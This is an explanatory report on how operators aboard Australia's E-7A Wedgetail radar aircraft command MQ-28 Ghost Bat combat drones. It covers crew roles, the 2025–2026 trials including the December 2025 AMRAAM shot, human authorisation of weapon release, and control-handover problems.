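# Control of MQ-28 Ghost Bat drones from the E-7A Wedgetail

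## The drone, the radar aircraft and the battle manager's job

The MQ-28 Ghost Bat is an uncrewed combat jet that Boeing designed in Australia for the Royal Australian Air Force (RAAF). The E-7A Wedgetail is a radar aircraft based on the Boeing 737 airliner, and it carries specialists who monitor the sky and direct other aircraft. In trials during 2025, an operator aboard a Wedgetail commanded Ghost Bats in flight. That December, the operator authorised one of them to fire a live missile, which destroyed a target drone.

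The Ghost Bat is a collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet that flies much of its mission by itself under the direction of people in other aircraft or on the ground. Politicians and manufacturers usually picture CCAs beside a fighter. In the Australian Department of Defence's *Funding boost for Australian-made Ghost Bat* (2025), Pat Conroy, Australia's minister for defence industry, said that the drone "transforms a single fighter jet into a formidable team". In the Wedgetail trials, the person in charge was instead aboard a radar aircraft that carries no missiles. Its battle managers are the crew members who normally build the air picture and tell fighters where to go by radio and data link, without flying an aircraft themselves. Reports of the trials mention only an "operator" and do not specify whether that person was a qualified battle manager.

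### The Ghost Bat

The MQ-28 first flew in 2021, according to Shephard Media's *Singapore Airshow 2026*. A small Williams International jet engine powers every version. The nose section comes off, so ground crew can swap sensors. Boeing has tried an infrared seeker, which finds aircraft by their heat, and an electronic warfare payload. It has also tried three or four other packages that Glen Ferguson, its MQ-28 programme director, declined to discuss in Gordon Arthur's *Australia prepares for next batch of ‘Ghost Bat’ warplane buddy drones* (2026). Two Ghost Bats in one formation may therefore carry different equipment, and whoever commands them has to know what each one carries.

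Boeing builds the drone in numbered blocks. Block 1 is the test batch. Block 2 is the first version meant for service, and Aviation Week's *Boeing Touts MQ-28 Maturity As CCA Market Develops* describes it as an operational version of Block 1. Block 3, which Boeing is still developing and wants to sell abroad, has 30 per cent more fuel, an internal weapons bay and wings that are each 3 metres longer. The earlier blocks have room for a bay but fly without one, and in the December 2025 shot the drone carried its missile externally. The missile was an AIM-120 AMRAAM, a radar-guided weapon that American and allied fighters carry.

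It is unclear how many weapons Block 3 will hold. In February 2026, Arthur wrote that the bay holds one AMRAAM or two small bombs. In June, D'Urso (2026) reported in *Boeing Unveils New Capabilities for MQ-28 Ghost Bat* that an upgraded MQ-28 could carry two AMRAAMs or four small bombs internally, with three optional external stations. D'Urso mentions more than one bay, so Arthur's figure may be per bay. The upgraded aircraft would weigh up to 5,400 kg at take-off, including about 2,000 kg of fuel, weapons and other payload.

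By Arthur's count, the RAAF has eight Block 1 aircraft in testing. It ordered three Block 2 aircraft in February 2024, then six more Block 2s and one Block 3 in December 2025 for A$754 million, which brings the small fleet to eighteen aircraft built or on order. Arthur says the air force is on course for ten operational Ghost Bats by 2028. That figure must include the Block 3 aircraft, which the Australian Department of Defence calls a prototype, so nine may be the safer figure. In February 2026 the first Block 2 aircraft was still in ground tests. Ferguson told Shephard Media that 2028 would bring "RAAF operations flying RAAF missions".

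Conroy has talked of at least three uncrewed aircraft for every crewed combat aircraft, and Australia wants each Ghost Bat to cost a tenth as much as a crewed one. Neither target is close to being met, but both explain why the RAAF cares who commands these drones, because at three to one, somebody has to manage several at a time.

### The Wedgetail and its radar

No. 2 Squadron flies all six Australian Wedgetails from RAAF Base Williamtown, north of Sydney. The main sensor is the Multi-Role Electronically Scanned Array (MESA), a fixed radar along the top of the fuselage. Unlike the rotating radar domes on older aircraft, MESA has no moving parts. It steers its beam electronically, so it can look in opposite directions at almost the same moment, or dwell on one area and check a quiet one only occasionally. According to Hartigan's *When the ‘shit got real’ for Australia’s Wedgetail*, a magazine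 report from around 2015, arrays on each side cover 120 degrees apiece, and a "top hat" array covers the remaining 60 degrees ahead and 60 behind. The side arrays are more powerful, so crews fly long, straight-sided orbits that keep one side of the aircraft facing the area of interest.

Published ranges for the radar differ. The Royal Australian Air Force's *E-7A Wedgetail* gives "in excess of 400km" and Hartigan gives more than 600 km. The curve of the Earth explains some of the gap. A Wedgetail usually works at about 31,000 feet, and from that height the curve hides anything at sea level beyond roughly 400 km. A high-flying bomber therefore comes into view much farther away than a low-flying cruise missile, whatever the power of the radar.

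When the radar detects something, the mission computer opens a track, which is a record of the object's position and movement that is updated with each new radar return. A track might show an unidentified object at 9,000 metres, heading south at 850 km/h. Fighters see the track on their own displays through Link 16, the encrypted data link that American and allied forces use. Hartigan reports that the Wedgetail can hold 180 tracks and run 24 intercepts at once.

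Two other systems help identify a track. A secondary radar sends a coded challenge, and a friendly aircraft's transponder replies. Passive receivers, which transmit nothing, detect signals from other radars and work out the radars' type and location, at up to 850 km according to Hartigan. The RAAF has since upgraded the whole fleet. Airforce Technology's *Australia completes E-7A Wedgetail upgrades under Project AIR5077* lists new identification systems, data links and mission computing among the changes.

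### Who sits at the consoles

Two pilots fly the E-7A, and a third joins them on long missions. The cabin behind them has ten mission consoles. Boeing's *E-7 Airborne Early Warning and Control* (2024) lists the standard crew as two pilots and ten battle managers, which is a simplification because not everyone in the cabin is a battle manager.

Pittaway gives the fullest public account of the cabin in *MILITARY E-7A WEDGETAIL*, having interviewed No. 2 Squadron during an exercise in 2018. Flying Officer Brodie Jones told him that the ten consoles are identical and that people sit wherever suits the mission. A mission commander runs the mission and deals with the flight deck. The systems officer keeps the radar, radios and data links working. A senior controller leads the surveillance and control officers, who talk to the aircraft. The senior controller also deals with air traffic control and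 ground radar units. One or two electronic support measures operators analyse the signals that the passive receivers collect.

The RAAF's current crew list has none of those titles. It names a pilot, a co-pilot, air battle managers and airborne electronics analysts. The RAAF seems to be listing trades, while Jones was describing seats. Jones's own titles are decent evidence for this. He was a surveillance and control officer when Pittaway met him, and three years later the Australian Department of Defence's *More personnel qualify for Wedgetail* (2021) introduced him as an air battle manager instructor. The same announcement still referred to electronic support measures operators. By March 2026 the Australian Department of Defence (2026) was using "airborne electronics analysts" for people who interpret live sensor data and pass it to mission commanders and pilots, which looks like the same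 work under a newer name.

It is less clear who ranks highest in the cabin. The Australian Department of Defence (2021) named the aircraft captain and the senior surveillance and control officer as "the two most senior roles on board", which seems to exclude Jones's mission commander unless one person holds both titles. But in the Royal Air Force's *Wedgetail seedcorn crews support Exercise Pitch Black 2022*, a British sergeant on exchange with the squadron gave his post as senior surveillance and control officer and said that he supervised the controllers and the surveillance team. That role is much closer to the senior controller of 2018, so the titles may have changed over the years. The question matters somewhat for an armed drone because a particular person has to give permission to fire, and public sources do not establish which seat that person would occupy.

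The controller does not have to be an officer. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) reported that two corporals had passed the battle managers' basic course in a trial of enlisted controllers, and that one of them was going on to No. 2 Squadron.

### A fighter mission with pilots

ADF Careers' *Air Battle Manager (ABM)* lists a 14-week basic course, which follows 17 weeks of more general aviation training. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) put the basic course at more than four months and announced the return of live control, in which students direct real aircraft. Students practise defensive counter air (stopping attacking enemy aircraft), offensive counter air (going after enemy aircraft) and force marshalling (getting a large formation into the right order at the right time). Neither source mentions uncrewed aircraft. Graduates start on the ground, and some later convert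 to the Wedgetail. Ground units do much the same work. No. 2 Squadron shared tactical command and control with two of them at Exercise Diamond Storm in July 2026, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Commanding the Storm* (2026).

The Wedgetail routinely managed more than eighty combat aircraft in one mission over Iraq and Syria, according to a squadron commander quoted in *A30* (2023), an official Royal Australian Air Force history of the type. On the first rotation, the youngest crew member, who was 22, talked to every fighter and tanker over northern Iraq while senior people managed the plan, his commander told Hartigan. The figure of eighty is a poor guide to how many drones one crew could handle, because each of those aircraft had a pilot who flew it and thought about what it was doing.

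In a simplified interception, fighters are patrolling a coast when the Wedgetail's radar picks up an object at long range and a track appears. The crew's first job is combat identification, which means deciding whether the object is hostile, friendly or neutral. A jet is probably hostile if it doesn't answer a coded challenge, isn't following a filed route and is transmitting with a radar that only the enemy uses. An airliner with a broken transponder wouldn't answer the challenge either, so crews look for more than one clue.

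Next the battle manager chooses which fighters to send, based on which are closest and which have enough fuel and missiles. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) noted that keeping count of fuel is part of the job in an account of a ground unit in Darwin. It described how the unit's controllers combine radar, data feeds and intelligence, then decide what to pass on and to whom. The fighters get a heading, a height and a description of what lies ahead, by voice or data link.

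Someone must then authorize the shot. Rules of engagement are orders that state when, against whom and on whose authority force may be used. An order might let a crew fire on an aircraft only after that aircraft has crossed a named line and ignored a radio warning, and might reserve the decision for a commander on the ground. Depending on the order, a battle manager either holds the authority to permit the shot or relays permission from someone who does. U.S. Air Forces Central says the crew's chain of command on the American E-3, an older radar aircraft, runs from maintaining the equipment through classifying aircraft to "making the decision to employ force".

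Australian accounts give less detail. When a Wedgetail deployed to the Gulf in 2026, its task unit commander said in Australian Aviation's *Deputy PM visits RAAF Wedgetail crew in Middle East* that the crew passes what it finds to defending fighters so that "they can go and prosecute those targets". He did not mention permission to engage. Australian battle managers probably pass that on too, since someone must and they are the ones talking to the fighters. There is no public information on how much of the authority to give that permission is held aboard the aircraft.

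Either way, the pilot makes the final decision. He points his own radar at the target, compares what he sees with what the battle manager told him, and fires or holds. He can hold fire even if he has permission to shoot. If the target heads for home or is the wrong aircraft, he may notice before anyone on the Wedgetail does.

### When the shooter has no pilot

If a Ghost Bat replaces the fighter, the shooting aircraft no longer provides that last check. Software flies the drone to its firing position, a data link carries the battle manager's permission to fire, and nobody aboard can look at the target and decide against the shot. Other people may still be nearby, as in the December 2025 shot, when the crew of an F/A-18F Super Hornet supplied targeting data.

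How much this matters depends on whether the drone holds fire while it waits. With a human in the loop, the weapon is not released until a person approves it. Boeing used this arrangement for the Ghost Bat's first bomb release. Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing MQ-28 Ghost Bat successfully executes first air-to-ground strike* (2026) reported on 1 December that the drone manoeuvred by itself to a release point and dropped the bomb only after a Boeing operator at a ground station had authorised it. With a human on the loop, the weapon proceeds unless a person stops it. A warship's close-in gun works this way in automatic mode, firing at an incoming missile unless a sailor intervenes, because the missile arrives too fast for anyone to approve each burst. If the person is busy or the link fails, a drone with a human in the loop does not fire, but one with a human on the loop goes ahead with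 the shot.

The battle manager also takes on work unrelated to shooting. A fighter pilot avoids other aircraft, monitors the engine and flies the jet home, so the controller on the Wedgetail can leave most of that to the pilot. The Ghost Bat's software does much of the flying, but a person must still be responsible for the drone. Boeing and the RAAF call this responsibility custodianship, and it covers the drone's safety in flight as well as oversight of its engagements.

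## What the trials from 2025 to 2026 showed

Boeing and the RAAF have disclosed four trials that bear on who commands a Ghost Bat. An operator aboard a Wedgetail was in charge in both 2025 trials. The 2026 trials were an exercise in the western Pacific, for which nobody has named the drone's controller, and a bomb release that a Boeing operator approved from the ground. Most of what is known comes from Boeing, which sells the drone, and the Australian government, which is buying it. Journalists filled some gaps with guesses and got a few details wrong.

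### One operator, two drones and a digital third

On 16 June 2025, Boeing (2025) announced that one operator on an airborne E-7A had controlled two flying MQ-28s and a third "digital aircraft" in a mission against an airborne target. TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bats Controlled From E-7 Wedgetail In Loyal Wingman Test* explained that the digital drone existed only in software. Boeing gave no reason for including it, but a simulated drone gives the operator a third aircraft to manage without the fuel use or collision risk of another real one.

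The real drones practised flying ahead of a crewed aircraft and protecting it. According to TWZ, the RAAF has wanted Ghost Bats to escort aircraft like the Wedgetail since the programme began, partly because guarding a radar aircraft keeps a fighter from other missions.

Boeing did not say where or when the flight took place. The Australian Department of Defence's *Key milestone in development of Australian made combat drone* (2025) places the flight at Woomera, the test range in South Australia, but does not mention the digital drone. The trial was part of a wider campaign, Capability Demonstration 2025, which ran from April to June according to The Aviationist's *Boeing’s MQ-28A Ghost Bat Fires AIM-120 AMRAAM at Target Drone* (2025), so the flight took place some time in the eleven weeks before the announcement.

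Reports disagree about whether the target was real. The Aviationist's *RAAF MQ-28A Ghost Bat Teams Up with E-7A Wedgetail AEW&C Aircraft* (2025) called it "a simulated airborne target", while Boeing and the Australian government wrote only "airborne target". The Aviationist relied on Boeing's announcement, which doesn't use the word "simulated". It also believed there was no official Australian statement, although the government had issued one three days earlier.

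Later remarks from Boeing suggest the target was real. Steve Parker, who runs the company's defence business, told reporters in November 2025 that a Wedgetail had controlled two live drones and a virtual one "with a target", according to TWZ's *MQ-28 Ghost Bat Has Fired An AIM-120 AMRAAM Missile*. He described the third drone as virtual but not the target. Ferguson, the programme director, told Arthur that the drones had gone out against "a representative target at a representative range". A real aircraft therefore probably stood in for an enemy one, which may be all that The Aviationist meant by "simulated". But Boeing has not said what kind of aircraft it was, and nobody has ruled out a computer-generated target.

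Nobody shot down the airborne target, whose identity is unclear. In *Ghost Bat works with Wedgetail to destroy airborne target*, Kadidal reported only a mission against the target, and the word "destroy" appears only in the headline. The drone did not launch its first missile until six months later.

Ferguson described the trial as the "find, fix, track, target" part of the kill chain, the sequence of steps in an attack. These four steps are detecting something, working out where it is, following it as it moves, and choosing a weapon and a shooter for it. The team left the last two steps, engaging the target and assessing the result, for December.

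He did not say which aircraft carried out which step, so it is unclear how much the operator had to do. The Wedgetail's radar could have found and tracked the target alone, leaving the operator mainly to send two drones to the right place. If the drones' own sensors did the tracking, the operator also had to interpret their data.

In September, Boeing and the RAAF declared the whole campaign complete. Janes reported that the drone had met five operational requirements four months ahead of schedule. The requirements included autonomous behaviours and "mission execution", which are so broad that the claim means little without the performance standards the drone had to meet.

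### The missile shot of 8 December 2025

The missile shot was part of Trial Kareela 25-4, a test campaign at Woomera from 17 November to 12 December. Wing Commander Phillip Parsons, who commanded the RAAF detachment, told the Australian Department of Defence (2025) that the team had gone from idea to shot in nine months. Boeing says the equipment was developed and tested in under eight months, so the two figures probably count from different dates.

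Boeing (2025) published the most complete account. The Ghost Bat, the Wedgetail and an F/A-18F Super Hornet took off from three separate locations. Once the drone was airborne, an operator on the Wedgetail took custodianship of it, presumably from a launch crew on the ground. The Super Hornet then joined the drone in formation and searched for the target. The target was a Phoenix, an Australian-made, jet-powered target drone that staff from the defence company QinetiQ launch from the ground. Boeing describes it as "fighter-class".

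After the Super Hornet identified and tracked the Phoenix, the targeting data went to all three aircraft. The Ghost Bat adjusted its position and received authorisation from the Wedgetail. Two arms pushed the AIM-120 down from its mount under the fuselage, and the rocket motor lit once the missile dropped clear. Boeing and the Australian government both say the missile destroyed the Phoenix.

Air Marshal Stephen Chappell, the chief of the air force, gave a slightly different account the next day. In the Australian Department of Defence's transcript, *Press conference, Sydney* (2025), he described a "handoff" of the target to the E-7, where the drone's custodian then "provided the command authorities" for the drone to engage and fire. Boeing described all three aircraft sharing the data, while Chappell said the target passed to the Wedgetail first. Both accounts could be right, because a network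 can carry the same track to everyone while one crew formally passes responsibility for the target to another.

Neither Boeing nor Chappell has said whether the Wedgetail's own radar also tracked the Phoenix. If it didn't, the operator had no independent view of the target before approving the shot and was relying on the Super Hornet's crew to have the right aircraft.

Chappell spoke of more than one Super Hornet, while Boeing mentions one. He may have misspoken, or a second jet may have flown along to film or to watch for safety. No one has said whether the operator worked for the RAAF or Boeing.

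The accounts agree on the main point, that permission to fire came from the Wedgetail. This was unusual, because in the usual concept a CCA is controlled by the fighters or bombers it flies with, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Australian MQ-28 CCA Downs Drone in Milestone Air-to-Air Test* pointed out. At Woomera, a fighter crew was flying beside the Ghost Bat with the target on its sensors. The RAAF could have let that crew authorise the shot, but gave the job to someone on the Wedgetail.

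It is unknown how much the Ghost Bat could have done without the Super Hornet. TWZ found no infrared sensor in photographs of the drones at the trial. The drone that fired had a prominent nose cone of the kind that covers an antenna. Ghost Bats can carry a radar, but nobody has confirmed that this one did. Neither Boeing nor the Australian military would say whether the drone could identify and track the target by itself, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

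It is also unclear how the missile was guided. An AMRAAM can receive course corrections by data link until its own radar takes over, and any of the three aircraft might have sent them. Defense-Aerospace's *MQ-28A Ghost Bat Completes First Live AIM-120 AMRAAM Air-to-Air Shot* (2025) listed the data links and the final sensor chain among the details that officials had not released.

The Aviationist also noticed that the released video shows the missile leaving the Ghost Bat and the Phoenix leaving its launcher, but not the hit. There is no particular reason to doubt the official account, but the public has to take the result on trust. Boeing's claim to a first covers only autonomous aircraft firing an AIM-120. TWZ noted that Turkey's uncrewed Kizilelma had already destroyed a target drone with a Turkish missile in late November.

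### Who fired, and after how many commands

A later report, Army Recognition's *Australia MQ-28 Ghost Bat Drone Teams with E-7A*, says that the Super Hornet "executed the missile engagement" and the Ghost Bat served as a forward sensor, citing information that Boeing published in February 2026. This is almost certainly a mistake. Boeing, Chappell and the defence industry minister all said within a day of the shot that the Ghost Bat had fired the missile, and the Australian military released photographs of it leaving the drone. Army Recognition's own picture caption says the MQ-28 launched it. Arthur's report that February also says the Ghost Bat launched the missile, with the Super Hornet supplying targeting data.

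How much the operator had to do is less clear. FlightGlobal's *MQ-28A nailed AMRAAM shot with minimal human input* reports four commands. That figure comes from the headline, the full article is open only to registered readers, and neither Boeing nor the Department of Defence lists the commands in its account of the shot. They could have included joining the Super Hornet, moving to a firing position, engaging and flying home, but this is a guess based on Boeing's sequence of events. The count may cover only the minutes around the shot, and it is unclear whether it includes the permission to fire.

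Four commands is plausible for a drone that flies itself and takes orders as tasks, but the number of commands doesn't measure the operator's workload. An operator who sends one order and then spends twenty minutes checking that the drone is carrying it out is busy the whole time. Whether the headline's "minimal human input" is accurate also depends on whose input counts, because a tally of commands to the drone leaves out the work of the Super Hornet's crew, who found, identified and tracked the target.

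### Valiant Shield, June 2026

The Ghost Bat then went abroad for Valiant Shield, an exercise the American military holds with its allies every two years. AVweb's *Boeing MQ-28 Flies With U.S. Air Force In Indo-Pacific Exercise* gives the dates as 22 June to 1 July 2026. D'Urso (2026) reported in *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Take Part in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* that the drone was a Boeing test aircraft with an infrared search sensor, based at Rota in the Northern Mariana Islands. On 27 June it flew over the Philippine Sea with an F-15EX fighter from an American test squadron, according to a photograph caption in DefenseScoop (2026).

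Nobody has said publicly who controlled the MQ-28 when it flew with the F-15EX at Valiant Shield 2026. Before the exercise, the American military promised in *MQ-28 Ghost Bat to Join Allied Forces in Exercise Valiant Shield 2026* (DVIDS, 2026) that a human would remain "in the loop for all critical decisions", but did not say where that human would be. After the flight, D'Urso could not tell whether the F-15EX crew had controlled the drone, as he wrote in *F-15EX Eagle II and MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fly Together During Valiant Shield* (2026). He did not rule it out, because American fighters had controlled other drones in earlier tests.

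A month later, 45eNord.ca's *Les drones australiens MQ-28 Ghost Bat Fighter pourraient être commandés par des pilotes américains* (2026) reported that it was still unknown whether any of the aircraft there had directly commanded the Ghost Bat.

A radar aircraft might have controlled the Ghost Bat during the US exercise. Australian Defence Magazine's *Boeing Ghost Bat participates in US exercise* (2026) lists the E-3 and the E-2D among the participants, and both are American radar aircraft whose crews direct fighters. The article does not name a Wedgetail, although its list ends with "various other" aircraft.

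It seems most likely that an operator on the ground controlled the Ghost Bat in June. General Kevin Schneider, the head of the American air forces in the Pacific, said in July that most of the activity with the drone had stayed within the test community. He said command arrangements and authorities between the two countries' air forces were something to examine later, which would be odd if American crews had already been commanding an Australian drone in June. TWZ also described American command of Australian Ghost Bats as a future possibility. Schneider's remarks don't rule out that an F-15EX crew sent the drone a few simple orders as part of a test.

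Because the drone's controller is not known, the exercise can't support any argument about control from Wedgetails or fighters. It is better evidence about basing, since the drone operated from a small island far from its usual range. According to D'Urso, it also took part in a trial of a forward arming and refuelling point, a temporary site away from a main base where aircraft take on fuel and weapons.

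### The bomb release

Boeing said its own operator controlled the drone from a ground station during the bomb release. Australian Defence Magazine reported on 1 December 2026 that the drone released a GBU-39/B Small Diameter Bomb, which glides to its target, from a distance that reduced the drone's exposure to simulated threats.

The report does not give the date or place of the drop. It was probably at Point Mugu, a naval air station in California, since the US Navy was a partner in the trial, the magazine mentions three Ghost Bat test flights there, and the file name of the accompanying photograph contains "mugu". The file name also contains the digits 110426, which would mean 4 November 2026 in American order or 11 April 2026 in Australian order. November fits better, because Boeing presented the drop as following Valiant Shield.

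Boeing said that the drone "successfully employed" the weapon against a designated ground target, but did not say whether the bomb hit, how far away the target was, or who had designated it.

No Wedgetail took part in the bombing trial. An operator at a desk on the ground gave the armed Ghost Bat permission to attack, the same step that an operator performed aboard a Wedgetail in December 2025. The case for giving this job to the Wedgetail therefore has to rest on what its crew can see or where the aircraft can be. The comparison is loose, though, because bombing a designated point on the ground usually leaves more time for a decision than shooting at a jet, and Boeing has not said whether both trials used the same control software.

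### What a trial on a range can prove

The 2025 trials showed that a person on a Wedgetail can take charge of a Ghost Bat in flight, control two at once, and give one permission to fire a missile, all of which could reasonably have been doubted before. It is much less certain how often such control would work, and under what conditions.

One hit from one shot is weak evidence of reliability. Suppose the whole sequence, from the operator's first order to the missile's impact, has the same probability *p* of succeeding on every attempt. If *p* were only 0.05, a single test would still succeed one time in twenty. To show with 95 per cent confidence that *p* is at least 0.9, the RAAF would need 29 successes in a row, because 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047, while 0.9²⁸ is slightly above 0.05.

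No air force would fire 29 AMRAAMs to find this out, nor would it need to, because the missile already has a long record on crewed fighters. The drone, the link and the operator are new, but a team can rehearse with them as often as it likes without launching a missile. Kareela 25-4 had been running for three weeks by the day of the shot, so there were probably rehearsals. Boeing and the RAAF have not said how many there were or how many went wrong.

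The target was also easy to identify. QinetiQ's staff launched the Phoenix for the trial, and everybody involved knew it was coming. Boeing says the Super Hornet "identified" it, but there was presumably little else it could have been on a controlled range. An operator in a real crisis might be looking at an airliner or a friendly jet. The trial did not test whether the operator would have withheld permission in such a case, or whether a late order would have stopped the drone.

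Boeing and its partners call the scenarios "representative" and "operationally relevant", but they have not published the distances involved. They also have not mentioned any jamming or any loss of the link between the Wedgetail and the drone, both of which a real opponent would try to cause.

Boeing and the RAAF have published no measure of the operator's workload, no error count and no timings, which are the most useful of the missing figures. If two jets approach each other at 900 km/h each, they get 5 kilometres closer during a ten-second delay between the operator's permission and the missile's launch. An outsider who had the timings could work out how early an operator has to decide. The error count would show whether controlling two drones at once was comfortable or close to the limit.

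The timing of the announcements also calls for some caution. The minister announced A$1.4 billion in new funding and the order for seven more Ghost Bats on 9 December, the day after the shot. A contract of that size takes months to negotiate, so the government must have been close to committing before it knew whether the missile would hit.

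## How control passes to the Wedgetail and what its operator commands

A launch and recovery operator, rather than the Wedgetail crew, normally oversees a Ghost Bat's take-off and landing. According to Glen Ferguson (Boeing, 2024), the operator hands the drone over after take-off to a crewed aircraft, "such as an E-7A, F-35A or F/A ...", whose crew gives it a task, for example a reconnaissance mission. When the mission is over, the crew hands the drone back, and the operator oversees the landing until the drone has stopped.

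American crews have long split Predator and Reaper flights in a similar way. An operator near the runway can talk to the tower and has a short-range radio link to the drone with little delay, which matters most close to the ground. The mission may be hundreds of kilometres away.

The Australian Department of Defence (2025) wrote in March 2025 that a launch and recovery operator and a "Mission Execution Operator" both sit in a ground control station, and that crews in the air can also control the drone. The operator on the Wedgetail therefore seems to take over the mission operator's job. Boeing's and the department's accounts of the 2025 trials do not mention whether a mission operator was also on the ground, ready to take back control. Someone probably was, because the drone was carrying a live missile.

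### What a handover has to settle

In a two-seat training aircraft, the instructor says "you have control" and the student answers "I have control", so both know who is flying. When one operator hands a drone to another, the two may be far apart, and the drone's computer also needs a record of whose orders to follow.

The US Navy tried a simple form of handover with T1, Boeing's test aircraft for the MQ-25 tanker drone. Naval Aviation News (2022) described several operators standing on a flight deck, each with a control stick and a small display strapped to one forearm. When the aircraft taxied out of one operator's range, an input on the display passed control to the next. The aircraft was moving slowly and everyone could see it, so a failed handover would have been obvious.

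A handover to a Wedgetail is harder because any radio message can get lost, including the one that confirms the handover. If the ground operator offers the drone to the Wedgetail and hears nothing back, the Wedgetail may not have received the offer, or its acceptance may have been lost. Confirming the confirmation doesn't help, because that message can get lost too. Computer scientists call this the two generals problem and have proved that no number of messages over an unreliable link can make both sides certain that they agree.

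One practical solution is to keep the record of who controls the drone on the drone's own computer. The computer stores the identity of one controller, changes it only after the current controller has offered the drone and the new one has accepted, and ignores flying orders from anyone else. This prevents two people from steering the drone at once, though one of them may be wrong for a few seconds about who is in charge.

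If two crews claim the drone, it follows the one recorded as its controller. If the ground operator releases control and the Wedgetail never accepts it, the ground operator remains the recorded controller. If the drone can't reach that operator either, it should behave as it would after any other loss of its link. Somebody also needs a way to take control without the controller's consent, in case the controller's console freezes. That override needs strong protection, because anyone who stole it could take over an armed aircraft.

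The handover must also specify which commands the new controller may send. A fighter crew might have permission to point the drone's sensor but not to change its route. On an armed drone, permission to fire must be listed separately, because a crew allowed to move the drone might not have the authority to approve a shot.

The drone's settings must also match on both consoles. In April 2006 an American border patrol Predator B crashed in Arizona after its pilot switched from a frozen console to the one beside it. A lever on the second console was set to cut off fuel, so the engine stopped.

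Boeing has published no handover procedure for the Ghost Bat. In its account of the December 2025 missile shot, Boeing wrote that the Wedgetail's operator "took custodianship" once the drone was airborne. It did not say whether a ground operator had to release the drone first, or whether the Super Hornet's crew could send it any orders. Ferguson's list of receiving aircraft suggests that a Wedgetail might one day pass a drone to a fighter mid-mission, but Boeing reported no such transfer in either 2025 trial.

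### A NATO scale for control

NATO's STANAG 4586 standard lets one country's control station work with another country's drones. It sorts a controller's access into five levels of interoperability. The examples in the right-hand column do not come from the standard.

| Level | What the controller can do | What it would mean for a Ghost Bat |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's data through someone else | A ground station forwards the drone's infrared picture to a Wedgetail |
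| 2 | Receive data directly from the drone | The Wedgetail gets the picture straight from the drone |
| 3 | Control the payload, such as a sensor | A crew points the sensor while someone else directs the flight |
| 4 | Control the flight, except launch and recovery | A Wedgetail crew sends the drone to a patrol area |
| 5 | Control the whole flight, including launch and recovery | A ground station runs the drone from take-off to landing |

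In Ferguson's sequence, the Wedgetail's control corresponds to level 4 of STANAG 4586, and the launch and recovery operator's to level 5. This is only a comparison, because Boeing and the Australian government don't mention the standard in their announcements of the 2025 trials. The Ghost Bat may follow it in part, or use a different one.

The scale is useful because "control" can mean very different things. A manufacturer could truthfully say that a fighter had controlled a drone when the crew had only moved its camera. The June 2025 trial clearly went further, since the operator sent two drones on a mission. But the levels measure technical access, and two crews with the same access could have very different authority to use a missile.

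### Orders that name a job

Even the launch and recovery operator gives the Ghost Bat commands rather than flying it with a stick. During his training, Parsons watched the aircraft carry out commands to climb, descend, change speed or go to a particular point, according to Boeing. These orders are already fairly broad, because the software works the engine and control surfaces.

A task-level command assigns a whole job. An operator might order two drones to patrol a line 100 kilometres long, between two heights, until a given time. The software works out the route there, the turns, the speeds and the fuel needed to get home. At 800 km/h, each leg takes seven and a half minutes, so an operator who had to order every turn would give sixteen instructions an hour to keep both drones patrolling. A single task-level command replaces all of these, and the software can keep the drones half a lap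 apart so that one of them is nearly always facing the threat.

The example is invented, as neither Boeing nor the RAAF has published the Ghost Bat's list of commands. Defense-Aerospace reports that officials described the human role in the December shot as giving high-level commands instead of continuous "stick-and-rudder" control. The drone reportedly needed only four commands. In *Boeing Australia Details New Features for Ghost Bat*, Vasile wrote that it received four "during the exercise", which sounds like the whole event and not just the minutes around the shot. He was relaying another outlet's report, though, so his wording is weak evidence of that.

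The software probably worked out the firing position that day, since Boeing wrote that the drone "adjusted its position" once it had the targeting data. Finding that position takes calculation, because a missile reaches farther when launched from high up, at speed, and towards an approaching target. It is unclear whether the drone moved as soon as it had the data or waited for the operator's order.

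It is also unclear whether the drone's software kept its distance from the Super Hornet or the fighter's pilot did all the position-keeping. Boeing wrote that the Super Hornet teamed with the drone "in combat formation", which doesn't establish that the drone held formation by itself.

A person had to give permission to fire, but Boeing has not said whether that permission was an order to fire at once or allowed the software to fire when the geometry was right. In the second case, the situation could change between the human decision and the launch. Boeing has not said how long any such delay was.

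A drawback of task-level commands is that the operator must spell out things a pilot would understand. A battle manager can tell a fighter pilot to protect a tanker, and the pilot will have a sense of how far to chase an intruder before the tanker is exposed. Software needs that distance as a number, along with a rule for what to do if a second intruder appears. Somebody has to set these limits before the flight or while the drone is in the air. If the limits are poor, the drone may follow its order exactly and still leave the tanker unprotected.

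### The software and the Wedgetail's own systems

Boeing Defence Australia, the US Air Force Research Laboratory and the Defence Science and Technology Group (DSTG), the Australian military's research organisation, jointly developed and implemented the software for the June 2025 trial, according to Boeing. The Australian Department of Defence (2025) named the same three among the contributors to the December shot.

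Boeing did not say who wrote which parts of "the software", or exactly what that term covered. A trial like this needs a program that turns the operator's inputs into messages, another on the drone that flies it according to those messages, and a way to show the operator what the drone is doing. The American laboratory might have supplied the drone's autonomy software, a message format or something else.

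Boeing wants customers to be able to replace parts of the software. Boeing's *advancing into the future* (2025) says the company was developing the MQ-28's architecture further to comply with "government-provided architectures", so that engineers could quickly insert and test autonomy software from other companies. A government reference architecture is a set of agreed connections between programs. If two companies follow it, one company's mission software should run on the other's aircraft.

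It is debatable how far Boeing's mission autonomy software follows government architectures. In December 2025 Boeing described it as "built on" open standards and government architectures, but six months later D'Urso listed compliance with the Government Reference Architecture among the upgrades still to come. Both statements can be true if the earlier software followed only part of the architecture.

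Interchangeable software has a drawback for the operator. Two drones with different autonomy programs might respond differently to the same order, for example by taking different routes to a patrol area or turning for home at different fuel levels. The RAAF would have to train operators on each version or require all versions to behave alike.

In Boeing's announcement, Ferguson called the June trial "a critical first step" towards making mission partners' software and communications systems native to the Wedgetail. Native software would run on the aircraft's own mission computers and appear on its ordinary consoles, so the operator in June probably used separate equipment, perhaps a laptop or tablet with its own radio. Boeing has not publicly described the equipment.

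With separate equipment for controlling the drone, an operator may have to find a target on both the Wedgetail's display and the drone's, then make sure that the two symbols refer to the same aircraft. A mistake could send the drone after the wrong aircraft. The operator also has to work wherever that equipment is. With native software, a crew could move control of the drone to another console if one failed or its operator became too busy, because the Wedgetail's ten consoles are identical.

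By the December shot, all three aircraft were receiving the same targeting data, so some of this matching may have been automatic. Boeing did not say whether the control software had moved onto the Wedgetail's own systems by then.

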